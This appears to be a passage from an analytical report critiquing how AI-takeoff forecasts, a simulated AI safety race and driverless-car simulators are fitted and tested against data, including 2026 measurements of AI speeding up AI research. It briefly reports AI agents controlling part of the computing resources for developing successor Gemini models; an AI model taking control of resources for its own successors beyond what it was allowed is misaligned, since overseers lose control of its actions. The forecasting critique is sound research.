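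Tom Davidson built the earliest of the four, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It simulates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, and thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. These estimates rested on indirect evidence, such as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the differences between animal and human brains. In Davidson's best-guess run, getting from the 20% level to full automation takes about 12 years through human investment alone, and about five with AI doing part of the work.

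Davidson fit some parts of the model to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and for hardware the figure was about five. But these fits describe research by humans, and the values for how much AI contributes were guesses.

Epoch AI programmed the model and, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, ran it on 10,000 samples of its parameter values. It later built a model of its own, GATE, in which the loop goes through the whole economy. AI automates ordinary work, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for chips and research. Software then improves according to

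growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where S is software efficiency and θ, φ and λ are constants. Spending is in dollars, and *GATE* (2025) explains that this avoids having to track human and AI labour separately. An AI system that takes over a researcher's work therefore has no direct effect on research in this model. It matters only through the economy.

GATE includes one calibrated number for automation, the share of tasks that AI performs at the start. Epoch AI chose it so that the model's spending on computing power, as a share of output, equals the real share. One adjustable number can almost always match one observation, so this match doesn't support the rest of the model.

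The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaced the simulation behind *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, AI also gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, found the model hard to follow and wrote a much smaller version in about 15 hours.

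### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's model appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S, S′ | Software efficiency and its rate of change | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
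| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
| α | Effect of more labour on research output | About 0.10 to 0.35 |
| ζ | Effect of more computing power on research output | About 0.52 to 0.88 |
| β | How fast improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
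| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | How fast automation rises with effective compute | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |

The function σ is the S-curve from the benchmark forecasts, and the logarithms are natural ones. (Kwa gives ranges for α + ζ and for labour's share of that sum. The ranges for α and ζ follow from those.)

The term L / (1 − f) represents the effect of automation. Suppose a company spreads 100 researchers evenly over ten equally demanding tasks, and AI takes over five. The researchers can then move to the other five, which doubles the number of people on each. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do, and that extra work on one task can't make up for neglecting another. Under these assumptions, automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff.

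Doubling research labour less than doubles research output, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and larger teams work less efficiently. The exponent α represents both effects. If α is 0.25, doubling labour multiplies research output by 2^0.25, an increase of about 19%.

The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into a share of tasks. When effective compute equals E, the share is 50%. Reaching 99% requires 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 1,000 times as much if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. With all the parameters drawn from their ranges, the median run reaches 99% in 2032.

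### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. Kwa accepts that a detailed model can be more accurate, but thinks it is also more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to its assumptions. The main example is a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which is also the assumption that differed between the 5%, 10% and 15% curves in the previous section. Changing this parameter alone can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons.

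Using fewer parameters can hide uncertainty as well as reduce it. Kwa assumes that extra work on one task can't replace work on another, while the AI Futures Model allows a little replacement and treats the amount as adjustable. Setting the amount to zero removes that uncertainty from the output of Kwa's model, even though the true amount is still unknown. Kwa's model also leaves out research taste, so it can't forecast what happens once AI exceeds the best human researchers.

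Kwa calls the eight parameter values "basically educated guesses". Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which guesses matter, and would also protect against overfitting if the values were estimated from data. The date of 99% automation depends mostly on β and v. Setting β to 0.9 moves the date to 2034, and it passes 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6.

Labour's share of the research effort hardly changes the date at which AI research becomes 99% automated, because automation and computing power are both growing fast. Reaching that milestone in 2032 would therefore be poor evidence that the feedback loop between AI and AI research caused it, since it could happen at about the same time if growth in computing power were the main cause.

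### When the inputs change

With Davidson's preferred settings, the Full Takeoff Model put full automation of cognitive work around 2040. People who later updated its inputs got dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about ten years could reflect either a failed forecast or a working model responding as it should to changed inputs.

The inputs were wrong. In the original interactive model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and later estimates put the rate at about 12-fold. Davidson had knowingly chosen a slow figure for software, a doubling every 2.5 years when most measurements gave one to two years, and had warned that a faster one would bring the predicted date forward by two to five years. The faster growth in effective compute is evidence against Davidson's input forecasts but not against the model's equations, which could still be right with correct inputs.

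But that defence covers only part of the revision. In one rerun of the model, faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. The rerun then added a guess that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations and moved the date to late 2028. The second step is recalibration, because it adjusted a parameter to match a guess about how much AI can do at a given level of effective compute, which the model was supposed to predict. The model's agreement with present-day automation therefore can't count in its favour after that step.

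The 2040 forecast therefore failed as a whole, since anyone who planned around it also relied on its inputs. The feedback loop remained almost untested, because it has little effect when AI does a few percent of the work. The 2028 date is a new forecast that has not yet been tested.

Changes to a model's structure can matter as much as changes to its inputs. With median parameters, the AI Futures Model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the April 2025 simulation did. Early automation speeds up research less in the new model, partly because of diminishing returns, and this accounts for about two of those years. Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input accounts for another year. These changes came more from rethinking the equations and fixing an error than from events in the world.

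### Why earlier data hardly test the loop

In Kwa's model, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies research output by (1 / (1 − f))^α. The table gives this multiplier for three values of α within Kwa's range.

| Share of tasks automated | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 1.78 | 2.24 |
| 99% | 1.58 | 3.16 | 5.01 |

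If AI did 5% of research tasks before 2025, the loop made research at most 2% more productive. Measurements of software progress are far too rough to detect an effect this small. The studies that GATE draws on found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months, and the faster rate is 78% higher than the slower one, so a model with no loop would fit the record equally well. Yet at 99% automation, the three values of α give multipliers from 1.6 to 5. This is why Kwa thinks a backtest is "likely not feasible".

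Older data offer a way to estimate α. In the equation, α applies to both human staff and automation, so researchers could estimate it from a company that doubled its research staff without adding computing power. Real companies, however, have expanded their staff and computing power together. The estimate would also depend on the assumption that automating half the tasks is equivalent to doubling the staff, which only data from a period of substantial automation can test.

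Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how little we can conclude from historical data. They studied how four AI companies divided their budgets between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as the prices of each changed, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, a huge supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with no more chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing power would eventually hold them back.

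Two model structures fitted to the same 27 yearly observations gave very different elasticities. When the input was raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes a runaway loop plausible. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which makes a runaway loop very unlikely. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kwa's equation assumes a value of exactly 1.

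The second structure fit the data better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, but this is a weak reason to prefer it because it has an extra variable and the data on experiments are poor. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research computing to training computing for one company in one year, and applied it to every company in every year. They also assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, so their data contain no examples of AI speeding up AI research.

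In Kwa's model, increases in a single variable, S, make AI both more efficient and able to do more kinds of task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research work done per unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Falling prices for a fixed level of performance are evidence about efficiency, but they don't measure μ, which determines how soon human work stops being the bottleneck.

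### Measuring the speed-up in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work for people to try to measure its effect. In August, the AI Futures Project stopped relying only on time horizons to date the automated coder. It added revenue and, as its preferred method, "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

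time until automated coder = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for d. With these values, the gap is 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in about May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, the date would be spring 2030, and if it were 4, autumn 2027, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049.

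The narrowness depends on the doubling time staying constant, and the evidence for any doubling time is thin. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey. The AI Futures Project lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison was unusually capable, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further in deference to colleagues.

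Experiments find smaller speedups from AI than surveys do. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks chosen by experienced open-source developers, and tasks with AI took 19% longer. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers (METR, 2026). Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers from the first study and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason.

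In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They estimated that it had multiplied that value by 1.3 as of March 2025, around when the first experiment measured a slowdown. Developers in that experiment also believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

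A third approach starts from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, and estimates

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The estimated speed-up stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how far coding can replace other research work. It is more sensitive to how useful the extra code is. If AI writes 1.83 times as much code for the same function, and helps most with unimportant code, the speed-up falls to about 1.8–2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

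Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change in OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. If the estimates are right, one person could not have done that much in a day without AI, but a few exceptional days don't show how much AI raises output on average.

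The next table puts these speed-ups into Kwa's model, where the speed-up equals 1 / (1 − f), and gives the effect on research output for two exponents. An exponent of 0.25 suits a speed-up that acts like hiring more people. Ryan Greenblatt estimates 0.55 for a speed-up that makes each researcher work faster, which raises output more than hiring does because a larger team has to coordinate.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Share automated | Research output, exponent 0.25 | Research output, exponent 0.55 |
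|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, new developers | 1.04 | 4% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| METR's experiment, returning developers | 1.22 | 18% | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| METR's survey | 2 | 50% | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | 2.5 | 60% | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 75% | 1.41 | 2.14 |

The rows cover different people and kinds of work, so their figures need not match. Still, the 2026 data are compatible both with a loop that adds 1% to research output and with one that doubles it. In April, Anthropic judged that AI's contribution fell well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. That judgement conflicts only with the last row's result for the higher exponent.

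The AI Futures Project was encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than passing a held-out test, because all three methods use the same model of how effective compute will grow and the same forecasters chose the parameters. The project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Eli Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting its parameters.

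The new data also created a problem for calibration. The AI Futures Project had assumed that humans alone would achieve the current rate of progress. As AI began to contribute, keeping that assumption would have counted some of AI's help twice, once as human progress and again as AI's contribution, making the forecast too fast. The August update removed the assumption.

### More computing power, or better use of it

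Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers doesn't show how much of AI's recent progress comes from that speed-up, because computing power has grown at the same time. Kwa, using Greenblatt's estimate, calculates the pace of AI research as (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. A researcher speed-up of 2.5 makes research 1.66 times as fast. Kwa says computing power triples every year, which makes research 1.64 times as fast. On these figures, one year's growth in computing power speeds up research about as much as all of AI's help to researchers since 2021–2024. More computing power is therefore another possible cause of METR's faster time-horizon trend, besides reinforcement learning and AI's help with research.

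Google DeepMind gave differing accounts in late 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its research. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend result to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing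 resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

The two statements may reflect different periods or different standards of evidence, but they could also both be true. In Kwa's model, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so progress can stay steady while AI contributes more. If the automated share rises from 25% to 50% in a year and α is 0.25, automation adds about 11% to research output. If software efficiency also grows 5-fold that year, raising β by 0.06 cancels the gain, and that is a small change given that Kwa's range for β is 0.7 wide. The model therefore gives a steady index with either a modest feedback loop and a slightly higher β, or no loop and a slightly lower β.

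Waiting for more automation is of limited help. If 1/v is in the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 90% automation takes about a 500-fold increase in effective compute, or roughly two and a half years at the early-2026 rate. Over that time, automation would raise research output by a factor of 1.5 if α is 0.25, while computing power would grow about 10-fold and raise output by a factor of 3.4 to 7.8, depending on ζ. The uncertainty about the effect of computing power is therefore larger than the whole effect of the loop.

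A company could run a clearer test by giving comparable research teams the same computing power, letting only some of them use AI, and comparing their results after several months. This would measure how AI labour affects research output, which none of the historical data isolate. METR's experience with software developers suggests that it would be hard to recruit teams to work without AI.

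## A model of racing AI developers fitted to a human experiment

Few AI companies would let outsiders run experiments on them, but researchers can pay volunteers to play a game about competing companies. Two researchers did this to study whether competition makes developers neglect safety, and fitted a simulation to the players' choices. The main results are three averages, so it is easy to check how informative the fit is.

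### Race models built without data

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of an AI race that used no data. In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and C, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity parameter, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster.

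Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, then

risk of disaster = 1 − C / (e × n)

as long as C is less than e × n. For two teams with C and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 67%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, later used this model to support a policy proposal, in which AI companies promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits. The promise makes losing the race less bad, which works like lower enmity and so increases safety. This conclusion also came from the equations alone.

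Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, wrote that theory was necessary because there was "no easy access to data" about the race. In their model, developers copy the behaviour of more successful developers. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and a very large prize is close, developers as a group do better by all being safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%. But copying leads them to safety only if the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should restrain unsafe development when the risk is between those two figures. The figures depend on the assumption that developers learn in this way.

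### Volunteers in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in such a race. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a single race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

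After the fifth round, and after each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser faced no setback.

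Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Across the 338 participants they analysed, the mean share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards was 55.8% at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

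They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, a rise in probability from roughly 46% to 67%. This result depends somewhat on the method. The preregistered type of regression allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe play than others. For players who had just chosen Safe, it reduces the effect on the odds from a factor of 1.9 to 1.3, and the smaller effect is just short of statistical significance.

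The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate associated being ahead with more Unsafe choices. A simpler regression, which gives race position the same effect in every situation, also associates being ahead with slightly more Unsafe choices, but the effect is not significant.

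Together, these patterns predict individual choices poorly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on part of the human data, using both players' previous moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. On held-out choices, its accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe choices, was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Four strategies that spread by imitation

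Fernández Domingos and Han built a simulation to explain the results. Each simulated developer uses one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's previous move.

The simulation works out what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. The strategies then spread through a population of 100 developers. When a developer using strategy B compares it with strategy A, the developer switches to A with probability

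1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the average earnings of the two strategies and β is the selection strength. Suppose A earns 20 units more than B. If β is 2, the developer is almost certain to switch. If β is 0.01, the chance is 55%, little better than a coin flip. The other adjustable parameter is the mutation rate μ, the probability that a developer tries another strategy regardless of earnings.

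When selection is strong, the best strategy takes over, and which one is best depends on the maximum risk. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a developer who does the same ties and earns an average of 68 × (1 − maximum risk), which is 27.2 units at 60% risk and 6.8 at 90%. Against the same opponent, a Conditionally Safe developer plays Safe once, stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps 16.6 units with no chance of a setback. At 90% risk, losing therefore earns more than tying, so Conditionally Safe spreads through the population. Once everyone uses it, nobody plays Unsafe except through mutation.

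Fernández Domingos and Han's reference setting has a β of 2 and a μ of 0.02. Pham and colleagues, who reconstructed the simulation, report that with these values it predicts Unsafe play in 99.2% of choices at 10% risk, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. The participants behaved very differently. Fernández Domingos and Han got much closer to the participants' behaviour by raising μ to 0.05 and lowering β to 0.01, which they interpret as allowing for noise in human behaviour.

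### A fit that one number can rival

Weakening selection and adding mutation both push the simulation towards an equal mix of the four strategies. In an equal mix, exactly half of all choices are Unsafe at every level of risk. This is because swapping the labels Safe and Unsafe exchanges Always Safe with Always Unsafe, and the two conditional strategies with each other. The mix stays the same, so Safe and Unsafe must be equally common.

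The participants' averages were all between 55% and 65%. Adding enough noise to the simulation's predictions of 99% and 2% will therefore bring them fairly close to the data, even if its account of racing is wrong. The table compares the participants with the reference setting and two baselines that ignore risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants' mean | Reference setting | Equal mix | Overall mean |
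|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% | 50% | 58.4% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% | 50% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% | 50% | 58.4% |
| Largest miss | | 54.5 points | 14.0 points | 5.6 points |

Predicting 58.4% for everyone gives an error of at most 5.6 points. A baseline with two adjustable numbers, as many as the simulation has, reduces the maximum error to 0.3 points by predicting 64.0% at the lowest risk and 56.1% at the other two. That baseline was easy to choose after seeing the results, but the simulation was also fitted to known results.

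Fernández Domingos and Han report that the fitted simulation captures the main pattern, which is a larger difference between 10% and 60% risk than between 60% and 90%. They compare its output, which is an average, with the median participant in each treatment, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulation matches the means more closely than either baseline does.

Averages are also easy to match. I calculate that players in an equal mix of the four strategies would choose Unsafe about 86% of the time after an opponent's Unsafe move and 14% of the time after a Safe one. The participants did so roughly 67% and 46% of the time. The equal mix therefore greatly exaggerates how closely people copy each other, even though it comes within 14 points of every average. The fitted simulation is not exactly an equal mix, but its developers also follow their strategies without error within a race,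 so checking how they respond to an opponent's moves would be a much harder test than checking the three averages.

### The prediction about low risk

The model predicted one part of the result before the data were collected. The original plan included only the 60% and 90% treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han updated their model after seeing that many participants started with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponents. The new version predicted clearer differences between treatments at lower levels of risk, so they added the 10% treatment and started collecting data for it in November 2024. Unsafe play was about 8 percentage points more common in that treatment than in the other two, and the differences were just significant (p = 0.049 for each, after correcting for multiple comparisons).

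Fernández Domingos and Han deserve some credit for predicting this before the data existed, but the prediction was not risky. Most people would expect players to take more risks when the penalty is less likely, even if they had never heard of conditional strategies. The two also report the direction of the predicted difference but not its size. At the reference setting, Unsafe play in the model differs by about 1 point between 10% and 60% risk and by 96 points between 60% and 90%, whereas the experiment found the difference between 10% and 60%.

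The change in risk may not account for all of the 8 points, either. The treatments ran at different times and with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of participants at 10% risk, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant.

The choice of strategies also weakens the support from the earlier data. Han and colleagues' 2019 model had no strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. The participants' behaviour suggested adding one, so the new simulation's ability to produce such behaviour does not test it. The 10% treatment was the only one that could guard against overfitting, but Fernández Domingos and Han then included it when comparing parameter settings, so no held-out data remain for the final version.

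### How unsafe racing could arise, and whether it does

The simulation shows that unsafe development could persist without anyone enjoying risk, as long as developers copy strategies that succeed and match what their rivals do. This is a possible explanation, but it is the actual one only if real developers, or at least the participants, behave that way for those reasons. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, make a similar criticism of models of human cooperation. Many of these models show how cooperation could have evolved, but not all come with reasons to think their details match real human populations.

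The experiment lacked part of the model's mechanism. Each participant ran one race and saw only one opponent, so nobody could compare strategies across a population and adopt the most successful. β and μ describe a process that did not take place, so their fitted values are best treated as tuning parameters. The simulation also has no rule for responding to race position, the effect named in the paper's title. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and treat the two conditional strategies as rough substitutes.

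They also acknowledge that competition was the same in every treatment, with one rival and the same prize. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, which might have been enough to make it popular. Their advice that policymakers should reduce competitive pressure may be right, but it relies more on theory than on this experiment.

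Researchers can measure parameters like β and μ directly. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 students play a cooperation game for money in groups of 16. Each player could see how much four neighbours earned. From thousands of decisions, they estimated a β of 1.20 with earnings measured in euros. Players whose neighbours were all making the same choice as them still switched 25–28% of the time.

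Comparing the two values of β requires converting the units. A unit in the AI race was worth 2 pence, so the fitted β of 0.01 per unit is 0.5 per pound, or about 0.4 per euro. The reference value of 2 per unit is about 85 per euro. The fitted value is much closer to the measured one, which gives weak selection some support from data not used in the fitting, though the games differ in many ways. But the measured rate of random switching is about five times the fitted mutation rate. A similar rate in the simulation would bring the population closer to an equal mix, where the level of risk makes no difference.

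Traulsen and colleagues' experiment also shows how noise can disable a mechanism that works in theory. In many models, people cooperate more if they keep the same neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters. The students cooperated no more with fixed neighbours than with neighbours who changed every round. Simulations with the measured amount of random choice matched the average level of cooperation in both conditions, because random choices rather than clusters determined it. A noisy simulation of the AI race could also match the averages while the mechanism it was built to illustrate has very little effect.

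The same dispute has come up over the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. People offer much more than simple theory predicts, and simulations with weak selection and high mutation can also produce generous offers. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) argue that such simulations still can't explain all the patterns in the data, such as the fall in rejections as offers rise. They also ask why selection should be weak for behaviour that matters so much to survival. The second objection hardly applies to a game played for a few pounds, but a simulation of the AI race should also have to match several patterns at once.

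### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for humans. The next table gives the rates at each level of risk for humans and five of the models. Its last column gives the share of a classifier's predictions that depended on the opponent's previous move.

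| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Weight of opponent's previous move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 34% |

GPT-5.4-nano is the most useful comparison. Its averages are within about 6 points of the human ones at every level of risk, so a simulation tuned to match people's averages would also come fairly close to this model's. But the opponent's previous move, which was the most informative predictor of a person's next move, did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. The classifiers for both were only slightly better than guessing, so their estimates of how much each predictor matters are rough. Matching the averages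 therefore doesn't establish which rule produced them.

Claude Opus 5 came closer to the simulation's reference setting at 10% risk, where it chose Unsafe almost every time, and at 90%, where it almost never did. But it chose Unsafe only 33% of the time overall, which implies that it also rarely did so at 60% risk, where the reference setting predicts 98%.

These results come from small samples, with only ten races per level of risk for most models in the table. The models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when they reworded the description of the game. The language models are a useful check on what averages can show, but their play is poor evidence about how people or companies would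 behave.

### Predicting a treatment left out of the fit

The existing data allow a better test of the simulation, which is this report's suggestion, not Fernández Domingos and Han's. A modeller would cross-validate by treatment, choosing β and μ to fit two of the treatment means and then predicting the third. The simplest baseline for comparison is the average of the other two means.

| Treatment left out | Baseline prediction | Actual mean | Miss |
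|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 56.1% | 64.0% | 7.9 points |
| 60% risk | 60.2% | 55.8% | 4.4 points |
| 90% risk | 59.9% | 56.4% | 3.5 points |

The simulation could do much better only on the 10% treatment. With about 100 participants per treatment, each mean has a standard error of at least 2 points, and probably more because partners influence each other, so even a perfect model would often miss by 2 or 3 points.

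This test would still favour the simulation somewhat, because its strategies came from the same experiment. New data would avoid that problem. Fernández Domingos and Han could fix the strategies and parameters, publish a prediction for a maximum risk of, say, 30%, and then recruit new volunteers at no more than £7 each. The prediction should cover both the average and how often players follow an opponent's Unsafe move. They could also randomly assign volunteers to a race or to the same task without a rival, which would directly measure how much of the Unsafe play is due to competition.

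## Simulated traffic and the crash rates of driverless cars

The race simulation could only be compared with a game, because no real race between AI companies has left a record of disasters to count. With driverless cars, researchers can compare a simulated crash rate with a real one. Engineers run driving software in simulated traffic and count how often it crashes. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has to report its real crashes to the US government, and it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

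### From recorded traffic to simulated drivers

A simulated test of a driverless car needs other road users, and the simplest way to supply them is to replay a recording of real traffic around the car. But if the simulated car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the replayed car behind it doesn't react and drives into it. According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), replay makes other drivers seem far more aggressive than they are, while simulators with hand-written rules make them too accommodating.

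A driving program's simulated crash rate can depend on the choice of simulator. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports an experiment in which the same program drove about 1.2 million miles in each of two simulators. The program had no accidents in SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator designed to be accident-free, but had 276 in a simulator built from recorded driving, or about 220 per million miles.

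Most newer simulators use neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The network takes in the last second or two of traffic, predicts how everyone will move next, and uses those predictions as input for the next step. Training sets the network's parameters so that the predicted movements match the recorded ones. Developers may then tune a few numbers separately, such as how often new cars arrive or how often a driver does something dangerous.

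In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give each simulated driver preferences for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, which the user can adjust. They predict that speed will be easy to control because every moment of driving contains information about it, and that safety will be harder because collisions are so rare in the data.

### Scoring a simulator on eight hidden seconds

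The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, tests simulators on held-out recordings. It has 44,920 test scenes, each 9.1 seconds long. Entrants receive the first 1.1 seconds and simulate the remaining eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The organisers then calculate how probable the real events were under each entrant's simulations.

They do this separately for nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For speed, they pool a car's simulated speeds from all 32 continuations into a histogram. If a quarter of them fall in the bin that contains the car's real speed at some moment, the likelihood for that moment is 0.25. The likelihoods are averaged over time on a logarithmic scale, and the final score is a weighted average:

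score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₉m₉

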